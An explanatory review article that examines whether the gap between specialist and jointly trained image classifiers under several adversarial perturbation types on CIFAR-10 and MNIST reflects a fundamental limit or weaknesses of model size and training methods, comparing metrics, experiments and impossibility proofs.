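# Is the Trade-off Between Robustness to Different Perturbation Types Fundamental, or a Product of Model Size and Training Method?

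## What is the disputed gap, and how is it measured?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Most are neural networks, and training adjusts their internal settings (weights) using labelled pictures. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered, barely noticeably, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) reports that an ordinary network labelled 95.7% of unaltered pictures correctly, but 0% once an attacker could add faint noise.

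Training can make a network robust, meaning that it still labels inputs correctly after an attacker changes them. But a network trained to resist one kind of change usually resists other kinds less well, and one trained to resist several kinds at once usually falls short of the best network for each. Researchers disagree about whether this shortfall is inherent in the data or comes from small networks, too little training data and poor training methods. Part of the disagreement arises because papers compute the shortfall in different ways and use different definitions of "fundamental".

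### Perturbation types and budgets

Most of the measurements use CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, for a total of 3,072 values, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation is a list of changes to those values. A perturbation type is a family of allowed changes, and its budget or radius, $\epsilon$, is the largest change allowed. Three common types limit the size of a perturbation as measured by a norm, a formula that turns the list of changes into one number. The norm budgets below are the usual ones for CIFAR-10, as in Croce and Hein (2022), *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*; the limits on rotation and shift are those of Tramèr and Boneh.

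| Perturbation type | How it measures size | Budget | A change that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | Largest change to any single value | 8/255 | Every value moves up or down by 8 of 255 brightness steps, like film grain |
| l2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 | Every value moves by 2 steps, except one that moves by 25 |
| l1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 12 | Four pixels turn from black to white |
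| Rotation and shift | Angle and distance | 30 degrees, 3 pixels | The picture tilts and slides by about a tenth of its width |

No norm budget allows every change that another allows. The film grain in the table has an l1 size of 96, eight times the l1 budget. The four white pixels exceed the l-infinity budget more than thirtyfold, and the l2 example exceeds both of the other budgets. The budgets were deliberately chosen this way, because if one set of changes contained another, a model robust to the larger set would be robust to both, and there would be only one type of robustness to achieve.

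Accuracies are comparable only at equal budgets, because a smaller budget makes an attack easier to resist. Budgets differ between papers. Tramèr and Boneh used 4/255 for l-infinity and about 7.8 for l1. *S2O* (2026), which presents a training method based on statistics of a network's weights, reports results at 2/255, 0.5 and 12, and again at 8/255, 1.5 and 12.

### Adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training, which sets two searches against each other. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, write it as

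$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image with label $y_i$, $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $\delta$ is a perturbation from the allowed set $\Delta$, and the loss $L$ grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner search simulates an attacker by looking for the perturbation in $\Delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer search adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

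The attacker searches in small steps. At each step, it computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move each value to raise the loss, then changes the values and brings the result back within the budget if it falls outside. The form of the step depends on the norm. For l-infinity, every value moves by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. For l2, the step is the gradient scaled to a fixed length. For l1, the textbook step changes only the value with the largest gradient. Tramèr and Boneh found this so slow that they built an attack that changes a set of the values with the largest gradients at once.

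A specialist is a model trained against only one perturbation type. Joint training uses the same formula, but $\Delta$ is the union of several perturbation sets, so for each image the attacker can pick whichever type does the most harm.

Testing repeats the attacker's search on new images without updating the model's weights. Because an attack can miss the most damaging change, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. The gap looks too wide if the specialist's accuracy is overestimated, and too narrow if the joint model's is. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that need no tuning, reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

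### Average accuracy, union accuracy and the robustness gap

Joint models are commonly summarised by average accuracy or union accuracy. Average accuracy is the mean of a model's accuracies under each perturbation type. Union accuracy is the share of pictures that the model labels correctly under every type considered, so one successful attack is enough for a picture to count as an error. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), a defence that combines several expert sub-networks, uses this definition for l1, l2 and l-infinity. Union accuracy can never exceed the lowest single-type accuracy, and it is often far below the mean. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated testing tool, examined ten models from the public leaderboard RobustBench and found that average accuracy over several norms was 11.2 percentage points higher than worst-case accuracy.

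Papers do not use terms consistently. *Generalist++* (2025), a paper on training several base models and merging them, has a column headed "Union" that reports the average of l-infinity and l2 accuracy. A reader who compared that column with true union accuracies would credit the method with robustness that the paper had not measured.

Tramèr and Boneh compare a joint model with specialists, each trained against one perturbation type. If robustness to one type did not reduce robustness to another, a single model could match every specialist on the type it was trained for. Its average accuracy would then equal the mean of the specialists' accuracies. Its union accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly under every type, would equal the lowest of them if the errors overlapped as much as possible. The robustness gap is the lowest specialist accuracy minus the joint model's union accuracy.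 In their CIFAR-10 test with l-infinity and l1 perturbations, the specialists reached 71.0% and 66.2%, and the best joint model had a union accuracy of 61.1%, a gap of 5.1 points.

The proviso about overlap carries more weight than it seems to. Suppose a model does match all $n$ specialists, whose accuracies are $a_1, \dots, a_n$ as fractions. Under type $i$ it fails on a share $1-a_i$ of the pictures. If all the failures fall on different pictures, the shares add up; if they fall on the same pictures, only the largest share counts. Hence

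$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i-(n-1)\Big)\ \le\ \text{union accuracy}\ \le\ \min_i a_i$$

The specialists score 71.0% and 66.2%, so a model that matched each of them on its own perturbation type could have a union accuracy anywhere from 37.2% to 66.2%. If its errors under the two attacks were statistically independent, its union accuracy would be 47.0%. A positive gap can therefore arise because the model fails on different pictures under different attacks, so the gap does not by itself show that robustness to one type conflicts with robustness to another.

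Published tables usually contain enough data to separate the two parts of the gap. Using ResNet-18, a small standard network, Croce and Hein report accuracies of 48.1% for the l-infinity specialist, 68.7% for the l2 specialist and 59.5% for the l1 specialist. A joint model trained on the worst of the three perturbations to each picture scored 45.7%, 66.0% and 48.6%, with a union accuracy of 44.0%, which is 4.1 points below the l-infinity specialist's accuracy. Of that gap, 2.4 points are accuracy lost on l-infinity, the hardest type (48.1% to 45.7%), and the other 1.7 points come from pictures that withstood the l-infinity attack but not another. The errors overlap heavily, as Tramèr and Boneh also found in their experiments, where most pictures were robust to every type or to none.

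The same figures show a weakness of the robustness gap. The joint model lost 10.9 points against l1 noise, by far its largest loss, but this barely affects the gap because l-infinity accuracy sets the standard for comparison and largely determines the union accuracy. The loss does show up in average accuracy, which falls from 58.8% for the specialists to 53.4% for the joint model.

### A ten-image example

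A model can match the specialist for each perturbation type and still have low union accuracy, which is the share of pictures it gets right under all three types. In a hypothetical test set of ten pictures, the specialists for l-infinity, l2 and l1 get 6, 8 and 7 right, each against its own type. A model that matches all three could have a union accuracy anywhere from 10% (6 + 8 + 7 − 20 = 1 picture) to 60% (6 pictures).

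Model A matches the specialists and fails on nested sets of pictures, which are 7 to 10 under l-infinity, 8 to 10 under l1, and 9 and 10 under l2. It is correct under all three perturbation types on pictures 1 to 6. Model B has the same three accuracies, but its failures don't overlap. It fails on pictures 7 to 10 under l-infinity, 2 to 4 under l1, and 5 and 6 under l2, so it is correct under all three only on picture 1. Model C matches no specialist. It fails on pictures 6 to 10 under l-infinity and l1 and on 7 to 10 under l2, so it is correct under all three on pictures 1 to 5.

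| | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Average | Union | Robustness gap | Competitiveness ratio, average | Competitiveness ratio, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, each on its own type | 60% | 80% | 70% | 70% | | | | |
| Model A | 60% | 80% | 70% | 70% | 60% | 0 points | 100 | 100 |
| Model B | 60% | 80% | 70% | 70% | 10% | 50 points | 100 | 100 |
| Model C | 50% | 60% | 50% | 53.3% | 50% | 10 points | 76.6 | 71.4 |

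B has higher average accuracy than C but much lower union accuracy. C is therefore the better choice for defending a system against an attacker who can choose any perturbation type. B is more informative about whether robustness to one type reduces robustness to another, because it shows no such reduction and still has the widest gap in the table.

### The competitiveness ratio

The last two columns use a measure from Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, a leaderboard for robustness to many attacks. They object that average and union accuracy leave out how hard each attack is. If even the best model can only guess under one very strong attack, every model's union accuracy sinks to the level of guessing, and the number no longer separates good models from bad. Their remedy divides a model's accuracy under each attack, $acc(h,P)$, by the best accuracy known for that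 attack, $acc^*(P)$:

$$\text{CR}_{\text{avg}} = 100\cdot \mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[\frac{acc(h,P)}{acc^*(P)}\right] \qquad \text{CR}_{\text{worst}} = 100\cdot \min_{P}\ \frac{acc(h,P)}{acc^*(P)}$$

The average form takes the mean of these ratios over all attacks. The worst-case form takes only the lowest ratio, so one neglected attack can give a model a low score even if it does well on all the others. The leaderboard covers nine perturbation types at twenty strengths each. In 2023, its best average score was 67.76 and its best worst-case score was 3.30.

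Both forms compare results for whole attacks rather than individual images, which is why model B scores a perfect 100. The worst-case ratio therefore can't replace union accuracy, but it does reveal losses that the robustness gap misses. For Croce and Hein's joint model, measured against their own specialist models, it gives 95 for l-infinity, 96 for l2 and 82 for l1, which shows that the loss is mainly in l1.

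The ratio's denominator is meant to be the best possible accuracy, but nobody knows what that is, so *MultiRobustBench* uses the accuracy of ResNet-18 specialists, averaged over three training runs. A larger joint model can therefore raise its ratio, even above 100, without coming any closer to the accuracy of specialists of its own size. When the specialists' accuracy is low, small differences in accuracy also have a large effect on the ratio. For example, 2% accuracy against a best of 4% gives a ratio of 50.

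Whether the gap grows or shrinks can also depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio, so a claim that scale narrows the gap means little unless the measure is specified. Suppose a small network has a lowest specialist accuracy of 40% and its joint version has a union accuracy of 34%, while the figures for a larger network are 60% and 52% (again invented). The absolute gap grows from 6 points to 8, but the relative gap, the shortfall as a share of the specialist's accuracy, shrinks from 15% to 13% because the specialist's accuracy is higher. Stronger attacks can have the opposite effect. If a larger budget cuts the small network's figures to 20% and 15%, the absolute gap narrows to 5 points and the relative gap widens to 25%. The result changes again if errors are compared instead of accuracies. Under the original attack, the small joint network makes 1.10 times as many errors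 as its specialist and the larger one 1.20 times as many, so by that measure the gap widens with scale.

### Four meanings of "fundamental"

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The dispute over robustness to several perturbation types needs a similar list, with network size as a separate entry.

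In the strongest sense, a fundamental trade-off would mean that the distribution of images and labels prevents any classifier from reaching high union accuracy. Evidence for this would be images of different classes that an attacker can turn into the same image, since any label for the result is then wrong for one of them. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification…* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) computes the lowest error possible on a given dataset in light of such collisions. For CIFAR-10 under l2 budgets of 1.0 and 2.0, it was zero, while the best provably robust models had errors of 60% and 80%. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are at least 0.21 apart in the l-infinity norm, whereas a collision at the usual budget requires a distance of about 0.06 or less.

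Both results are evidence against the claim that robustness is impossible for a single norm, but neither covers the union of norms. A cat picture altered within the l-infinity budget might be identical to a dog picture altered within the l1 budget, even if altering both pictures under the same norm could never make them match. Both results also cover only the pictures that were collected, and the full distribution may contain closer pairs from different classes.

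A ceiling below 100% would not settle whether the trade-off is fundamental. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that the strongest model misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images, and it classifies 727 of those as invalid because they were no longer fair examples of their label. It puts human accuracy on the full set at about 90%. That ceiling limits both specialists and joint models. The data distribution could force the gap measured today only if the best possible union accuracy were lower than what today's specialists already achieve.

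**There may be too little data** to identify a good joint classifier, even if one exists. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that, for a simple artificial distribution, robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the algorithm or type of model. But Bubeck and colleagues showed that, for a broad set of tasks, relatively few examples are enough to find a robust classifier if one exists, though the computing time may be enormous. If data are the limit, union accuracy should be high on the training pictures and much lower on new ones, and the gap should narrow as pictures are added with all else fixed. A training method that closed the gap on the same pictures would refute this explanation.

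**Networks of a given size cannot represent it.** Evidence for this would be union accuracy that stalls even on the training images but rises with the number of parameters. A single network of the given size that reached the target union accuracy, however it was obtained, would refute the claim. Failure to reach the target would not prove it, because a network may be able to represent something it fails to learn. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) provides the closest theory. It constructs tasks for which robust classifiers exist but no efficient ones do. However, its notion of efficiency is much coarser than a parameter count, and its tasks are based on error-correcting codes and look nothing like classifying photographs.

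**One explanation for the gap is that known training methods miss a solution the network could represent.** Any change of training method that narrows the gap with the network and data held fixed supports this explanation. Tramèr and Boneh give an example using CIFAR-10, where rotating a picture leaves black corners. A simple rule could send pictures with black corners to a network trained against rotations and all others to a network trained against l-infinity perturbations. This would match the average accuracy of the two specialist networks, which Tramèr and Boneh's joint training did not reach. The rule uses two networks, so it does not prove that one network of the original size could do as well, and it does not guarantee any level of union accuracy.

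Failed attempts cannot refute this last reading, since the next method may succeed. Refuting it would take a proof of one of the other limits, or a proof that no efficient method exists. Degwekar and colleagues doubt that a proof of the second kind will come from natural images. They showed that any task that has an efficient robust classifier but is too hard to learn, under their strict definition of hardness, could be used to build one-way functions, a basic ingredient of cryptography. They would find it very surprising if photographs of cats and trucks could be used that way.

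## What did the first experiments find, and were their methods to blame?

The first experiments on robustness to several perturbation types date from 2018 to 2020. Several attacked or reused networks from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), in which Aleksander Madry and colleagues established adversarial training against l-infinity noise. The paper's best network for MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, labelled more than 89% of pictures correctly under attack, and its CIFAR-10 network labelled 46% correctly. The paper also found that a network's capacity, meaning how complex a function it can represent, plays an important role in robustness. The experiments that followed varied the attacks and training methods but not capacity.

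### Robust to one type, weak against others

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked the 2017 MNIST network with types of perturbation it had not been trained on. With pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1, its accuracy was 88% against l-infinity perturbations of 0.3, 35% against l2 perturbations of 1.5, and 0% when the attacker could change any 12 pixels. An undefended network scored 19% on the 12-pixel test. The 2017 evaluation had missed the l2 weakness. The median l2 change needed to fool the network was reported as above 5, but Schott and colleagues fooled it with a median change of 1.4. They used the Boundary Attack, which relies only on the label a network returns, not gradients.

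Their own defence, analysis by synthesis (ABS), does not use adversarial training. It fits one generative model to each digit, searches each model for the image that best matches the input, and returns the digit whose model gave the best match. A second version, Binary ABS, first rounds every pixel to black or white. ABS scored 80% against l2 perturbations and 8% against l-infinity perturbations, while Binary ABS scored 39% and 77%, so neither can have a union accuracy above 39%.

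Rounding accounts for much of this reversal. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a change of 0.3 rarely pushes one across the midpoint, and rounding erases the change. But rounding helps an l2 attacker. A budget of 1.5 can raise nine black pixels to the midpoint, and rounding then turns them white. Without rounding, the same budget can turn only two black pixels fully white. When Schott and colleagues added rounding to an ordinary network, its l-infinity accuracy rose from 0% to 64% and its l2 accuracy fell from 8% to 3%. This is a real trade-off, but it comes from one processing step that suits black-and-white digits. ABS itself performed poorly on photographs, labelling only 54% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly in a preliminary trial.

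A larger study used photographs at a more realistic resolution. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50, a standard mid-sized network, on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. They used five perturbation types: the three norms, elastic warping, and changes to the values that JPEG compression stores. They trained specialists against each type at a range of budgets, then tested them against 32 attacks covering all five types.

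Robustness often failed to transfer, and training against one type sometimes reduced robustness to others. Specialists trained on strong elastic warping became better at resisting it but worse at resisting everything else. Specialists trained on l2 noise did slightly worse than l-infinity specialists against l-infinity attacks but better against all the others. Kang and colleagues also showed that the choice of budgets can easily mislead. By deliberately picking ranges of unequal strength, they could make the l1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they were in the full results.

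These results show that training a network against one type of perturbation is a poor general defence. Kang and colleagues never trained one network against several types, so the results do not show that a general defence is impossible.

### The first joint training experiments

Tramèr and Boneh did so in 2019. They took the 2017 paper's network designs, a small convolutional network for MNIST and a wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, and compared two methods of joint training. Both begin by running a separate attack $A_i$ for each of the $n$ perturbation types on every training picture $x$ with label $y$. They then differ in the loss they minimise:

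$$L_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(A_i(x)),y\big) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{max}}=\max_{i}\, L\big(f(A_i(x)),y\big)$$

The "avg" method trains on all the altered copies of a picture, while the "max" method trains only on the copy with the highest loss. Both need one attack per perturbation type, so the compute needed for training grows in proportion to the number of types.

Tramèr and Boneh limited perturbations on MNIST to 0.3 in the l-infinity norm, 2 in l2 and 10 in l1. On CIFAR-10, they paired l-infinity noise with l1 noise, and separately with rotations and shifts. They trained the CIFAR-10 networks for 80,000 steps, or about 205 passes through the data, and tested each network on 1,000 images. The tests included 100-step gradient-based attacks, restarted from 20 random points on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, and attacks that use no gradients.

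On CIFAR-10, the max method had the best union accuracy against l1 and l-infinity noise, at 61.1%, and avg reached 59.4%. The max network's union accuracy was 5.1 points below the l1 specialist's accuracy against l1 noise, which was the lower of the two specialists' scores on their own noise types. Most of this gap is a real loss of robustness to l1 noise, against which the max network scored 62.5%, 3.7 points below the specialist. The other 1.4 points came from images it classified correctly under l1 noise but not under l-infinity noise. Against l-infinity noise it scored 65.7%, 5.3 points below the l-infinity specialist. Joint training still helped, since the best specialist had a union accuracy of only 53.1%.

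The test set had only 1,000 pictures. If the two accuracies came from independent samples, the 95% margin of error on their difference would be about 4.2 points, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain. In another comparison in the same paper, the max-trained CIFAR-10 network has a union accuracy of 59.0%, which would widen the gap to 7.2 points.

On MNIST with l-infinity noise and rotations, the specialists reached 91.4% and 94.6%, so a joint network could ideally have a union accuracy of 91.4%, but the best one reached 83.8%. The worst result came from MNIST with all three norms. The specialists scored 91.1% on l-infinity, 78.5% on l1 and 71.8% on l2, but the joint networks had union accuracies of only 49.9% (avg) and 52.4% (max).

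### Gradient masking on MNIST

Part of that collapse has a specific cause, which is easiest to see in the l-infinity specialist. The first layer of this network applies small filters to the picture. Tramèr and Boneh found that the weights in nearly all of these filters were close to zero, except in three filters that each had a single large weight. Each of the three computes

$$z=\max\big(0,\ \alpha\,(x-t)\big), \qquad t = 0.3 \text{ or } 0.7$$

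where $x$ is the brightness of one pixel and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The output stays at zero until the brightness passes the threshold $t$. With an l-infinity budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most and can lower a white pixel to 0.7 at most. Neither change crosses a threshold, so the filters barely react. Against l-infinity noise, this is a genuine defence.

The threshold gives no such protection against l1 and l2 attacks, which can concentrate the change on a few pixels. An l2 budget of 2 is enough to turn four black pixels fully white, and an l1 budget of 10 is enough for ten. Those pixels go far past the threshold and switch the filters on. But a gradient-based attack has trouble finding them. Brightening a black pixel slightly doesn't change the filter's output, so the gradient through the filter is zero and doesn't indicate which pixels to brighten,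 even though brightening the right ones would change the label. The network appears robust because the attack's search fails, a problem known as gradient masking.

Attacks that use no gradients expose the weakness. Schott and colleagues' Pointwise Attack adds black and white specks until the model mislabels the image, then restores the original pixels one by one wherever the label stays wrong. The l-infinity specialist's accuracy was 66.9% under Tramèr and Boneh's gradient-based l1 attack but only 15.0% under the Pointwise Attack. For l2, its accuracy was 78.1% under the standard gradient attack and 14.0% under the Boundary Attack.

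Joint training on MNIST had the same problem because it used only gradient-based attacks. Both joint networks learned threshold filters, which lower the training loss for all three norms but protect against only one. The max network scored 75.7% against the standard l2 gradient attack but 56.0% when all l2 attacks were counted.

The training objective favours the wrong solution. Against the l2 gradient attack, the l-infinity specialist scored 78.1% and the l2 specialist 74.7%, even though the l2 specialist had trained on that attack. The l2 specialist would have had a lower training loss if it had learned threshold filters. It is robust to l2 noise only because its training happened to reach a different solution.

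The three-norm result on MNIST is therefore partly a failure of training, and weak evidence for a trade-off in the data. But masking does not explain the whole result, because adding the other two norms to training did reduce robustness to l-infinity noise. The specialist network's accuracy on that noise was 91.1%, compared with 71.7% for the max network, and gradient-based attacks work well for that norm.

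The results on CIFAR-10 show no comparable masking: the max network kept 83.4% accuracy under the Pointwise Attack, but only 63.1% under the gradient-based l1 attack. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of Tramèr and Boneh's paper also noted this, added that the trade-off looked smaller on CIFAR-10, and suggested that some of the results might be artifacts of MNIST.

### Perfect accuracy on the training pictures

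The joint CIFAR-10 networks could fit the data but failed to generalise. They reached 100% accuracy on their training pictures under the attacks they trained against, and made errors only on new pictures. For the max network, training accuracy was 38.9 points higher than union accuracy on new pictures. For the l1 specialist, the gap on its own perturbation type was at most 33.8 points, since its test accuracy was 66.2%.

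Tramèr and Boneh suggested that the joint networks may memorise more because they fail to find features that are robust to both attacks. Such features might not exist, which would fit a trade-off in the data. Tramèr and Boneh proved that none exist in a simple artificial distribution. Or the features might exist but be hard to identify from 50,000 training pictures. A third possibility is that training leads to memorisation even though a better solution is available. Perfect training accuracy is compatible with all three explanations.

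Model size could still play a role. A network can be large enough to fit its training images and still generalise less well than a larger one, so the result rules out only the simplest explanation based on size, that the network was too small to fit the data. Tramèr and Boneh could have tested whether a larger network generalises better by repeating the experiment with a wider one, but their appendices contain no such test, and none of the three NeurIPS reviewers asked for one.

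### Multi steepest descent

Maini and colleagues replied with a new training method. They argued that the max and avg methods search badly for the worst perturbation, because each attack runs to the end under its own norm and makes no use of the changes that the other norms allow. Their alternative, multi steepest descent (MSD), builds one perturbation and reconsiders the norm at every step:

1. Start with no perturbation.
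2. From the current perturbation, take one step for each norm, using that norm's own step rule, and bring each result back within that norm's budget. With three norms, this gives three candidates.
3. Compute the network's loss on each candidate and keep the one with the highest loss.
4. Repeat from step 2, for 50 steps on CIFAR-10 and 100 on MNIST, then train on the final perturbation.

An MSD attack can begin with l2 steps and finish with l1 steps, which three separate attacks can't do. The result always lies within at least one of the budgets, because the last step ends by enforcing one.

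On CIFAR-10, MSD reached a union accuracy of 47.0%, against 40.6% for avg and 34.9% for max. These results are for ResNet-18 with budgets of 0.03 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1. Most of the improvement over avg came from l-infinity noise, where accuracy rose from 42.5% to 48.0%, while accuracy on the other two norms fell slightly. On MNIST, with the same three budgets as Tramèr and Boneh, MSD reached 58.4%, against 42.1% for max and 34.9% for avg.

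The older methods were also hard to tune. In a search over many training settings on MNIST, max passed 40% union accuracy in only about a tenth of the runs, whereas MSD passed 50% in about 40% of them. To get their best max result, Maini and colleagues had to stop training after four passes through the data, before the network became biased towards l-infinity robustness. Of the two older methods, max did better on MNIST and avg did better on CIFAR-10. A gap measured with either method may therefore be due as much to the tuning as to the data.

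Maini and colleagues also trained an MSD network on CIFAR-10 using the same wide ResNet design, norms and budgets as Tramèr and Boneh, which allows a more direct comparison. The table below compares the union accuracies with the lowest specialist accuracy in each test.

| Test | Lowest specialist | Avg | Max | MSD | Gap, best older method | Gap, MSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity and l1, budgets of Tramèr and Boneh | 66.2% | 59.4% | 61.1% | 63.2% | 5.1 points | 3.0 points |
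| CIFAR-10, three norms, Maini and colleagues | 50.7%* | 40.6% | 34.9% | 47.0% | 10.1 points | 3.7 points |
| MNIST, three norms, specialists of Tramèr and Boneh | 71.8% | 49.9% | 52.4% | 65.2% | 19.4 points | 6.6 points |
| MNIST, three norms, Maini and colleagues | 69.2% | 34.9% | 42.1% | 58.4% | 27.1 points | 10.8 points |

*Leaves out the l1 specialist, which failed.

MSD narrowed the gap in every test without using new data, and in the first row the network design was also unchanged. This is direct evidence that the training method caused part of the gap, though how large a part is less certain.

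The first row probably overstates MSD's advantage over max. Maini and colleagues ran their attacks there without random restarts, to match what they took to be Tramèr and Boneh's procedure, but Tramèr and Boneh describe 20 restarts on CIFAR-10. In Maini and colleagues' experience, using up to ten restarts lowers accuracy by 5 to 10 points, so the 2.1-point advantage might disappear under an equal test. The two MNIST rows show how much the evaluation matters, since the same MSD network scored 65.2% under the weaker test and 58.4% under the stronger one.

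The specialists in the second row are not a reliable measure of the best robustness possible against each attack type. The l1 specialist scored 69.1% against the gradient attack it trained on but only 7.9% against all l1 attacks together, so we can't tell from this experiment how much l1 robustness the MSD network gave up. The l2 specialist scored 61.6% against l2 attacks, below the MSD network's 64.3%, which suggests that a better l2 specialist is possible. Better specialists could widen the gap between them and the MSD network again.

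The two papers' diagnoses are also in tension. Maini and colleagues blamed the older methods for failing to minimise the worst-case training loss, yet Tramèr and Boneh's joint CIFAR-10 networks already had perfect training accuracy. Both can be right if the older training attacks were too weak to find the worst perturbations. Measuring the older networks' training accuracy under MSD attacks would have tested this, but Maini and colleagues reported accuracy only on test images.

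The reply also did not test the effect of model size. The wide ResNet has about four times as many parameters as the ResNet-18, but Maini and colleagues trained the larger network against two norms at smaller budgets and the smaller one against three norms at larger budgets. The difference between 3.0 and 3.7 points in the table therefore does not show whether a larger network narrows the gap.

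## Do the impossibility proofs carry over to natural images?

MSD closed only part of the gap, perhaps because no classifier could do better on the same data. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can resist both l-infinity and l1 perturbations on an artificial distribution. Whether the proof applies to photographs depends on how closely they resemble that distribution.

### A distribution that rules out joint robustness

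Every example in the distribution has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $d+1$ numbers called features, which stand in for pixel values:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,1),\quad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

The strong feature, $x_0$, usually equals the label. Each weak feature, $x_1$ to $x_d$, is drawn from a bell curve whose centre is shifted slightly towards the label, by an amount $\eta$ that depends on a constant $\alpha$. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but thousands together predict it well. With $\alpha=2$ and 3,072 weak features, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the shift is only 0.036, yet the sign of the weak features' sum matches the label 97.7% of the time.

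The two kinds of noise damage different features. An l-infinity attacker with a budget of $2\eta$ can shift every weak feature by 0.072, which makes them correlate with the wrong label, but the same shift barely affects $x_0$. An l1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip $x_0$ from +1 to −1, but using that budget on the weak features instead would change their sum by only 2, and the sum averages 111. So a classifier that uses only $x_0$ resists l-infinity noise, and one that uses only the sum resists l1 noise.

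No classifier can do both. Suppose the l-infinity attacker shifts the weak features of every example labelled +1. The strong features of these examples still point to +1, but their weak features now lean towards −1. Suppose the l1 attacker flips the strong feature of every example labelled −1. These examples also end up with strong features that point to +1 and weak features that lean towards −1. The two groups now have exactly the same distribution but opposite labels, so any answer that is right for one group is wrong for the other. The same happens with the signs reversed. Writing $r_\infty$ and $r_1$ for the two perturbations, every classifier $f$ therefore satisfies

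$$\Pr[f(x+r_\infty)=y]+\Pr[f(x+r_1)=y]=1$$

Its average error is at least 1/2, the error of a classifier that always answers +1, and its union error is at least as high.

The argument applies to any classifier and concerns the whole population rather than a sample, so neither a larger network nor more training data would help. Tramèr and Boneh extended the result to other pairs of norms and, in a slightly weaker form, to l-infinity noise paired with rotations and shifts.

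### What photographs would need to have in common with it

The proof requires that attackers can make examples from different classes indistinguishable within their perturbation budgets. It also requires that l-infinity robustness depend on a single feature that l1 noise can flip, and that no other feature survive both kinds of noise.

Modest changes to the distribution undo the result. If the l-infinity budget is $\eta/2$ instead of $2\eta$, the attacker can only halve the weak features' average shift toward the correct label, and the sign of their sum still matches the label for 84% of examples under either attack. Tramèr and Boneh also describe settings of the same distribution in which a classifier can resist the union of l-infinity and l1 noise, provided it does more than compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold.

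Redundancy has an even larger effect. Suppose each example has seven independent strong features, each right 95% of the time, and the classifier adds them up. An l1 budget of 2 can reverse the sign of the total only if at least three of the seven were already wrong, which happens for about 0.4% of examples. L-infinity noise does even less damage, so union accuracy is 99.6%. Photographs seem to have plenty of this redundancy. The outline, wheels and windows of a truck cover hundreds of pixels, far more than the four that the usual l1 budget can turn from black to white. But this is only suggestive, because networks may not use the same features as people.

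Measured accuracies are a more direct check. In the artificial distribution, a classifier's accuracies under the two attacks cannot total more than 100%. In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiment, the l-infinity specialist stayed within that limit, with a total of 90%, because its accuracy against l1 noise was only about 19%. The other networks exceeded it. The l1 specialist still had 53.4% accuracy against l-infinity noise, for a total of about 120%, and the max network's total was 128%. Stronger attacks might lower these figures, but they would have to remove 28 points from the max network's total to bring it down to the limit. Networks can therefore learn some features of photographs that survive both kinds of noise.

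A partial overlap, affecting only some pictures, is still possible. The lowest specialist accuracy in that experiment was 66.2%, so the data could force a gap only if every jointly robust classifier had to get at least 33.8% of pictures wrong. If attackers cannot make a picture identical to one from another class, a classifier can get it right without getting any other picture wrong. More than a third of CIFAR-10 pictures would therefore have to be open to such matches.

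Tramèr and Boneh did not claim that photographs are like this. They wrote that such distributions "need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice". They hypothesized that networks are vulnerable because they learn "superficial data statistics" that share some properties of these simple distributions. The l-infinity specialist fits the hypothesis well, because it learned features that l1 noise destroys even though the same pictures contained features that survive both kinds of noise. If the hypothesis is right, the theorem describes what networks tend to learn, and training them differently could change the outcome.

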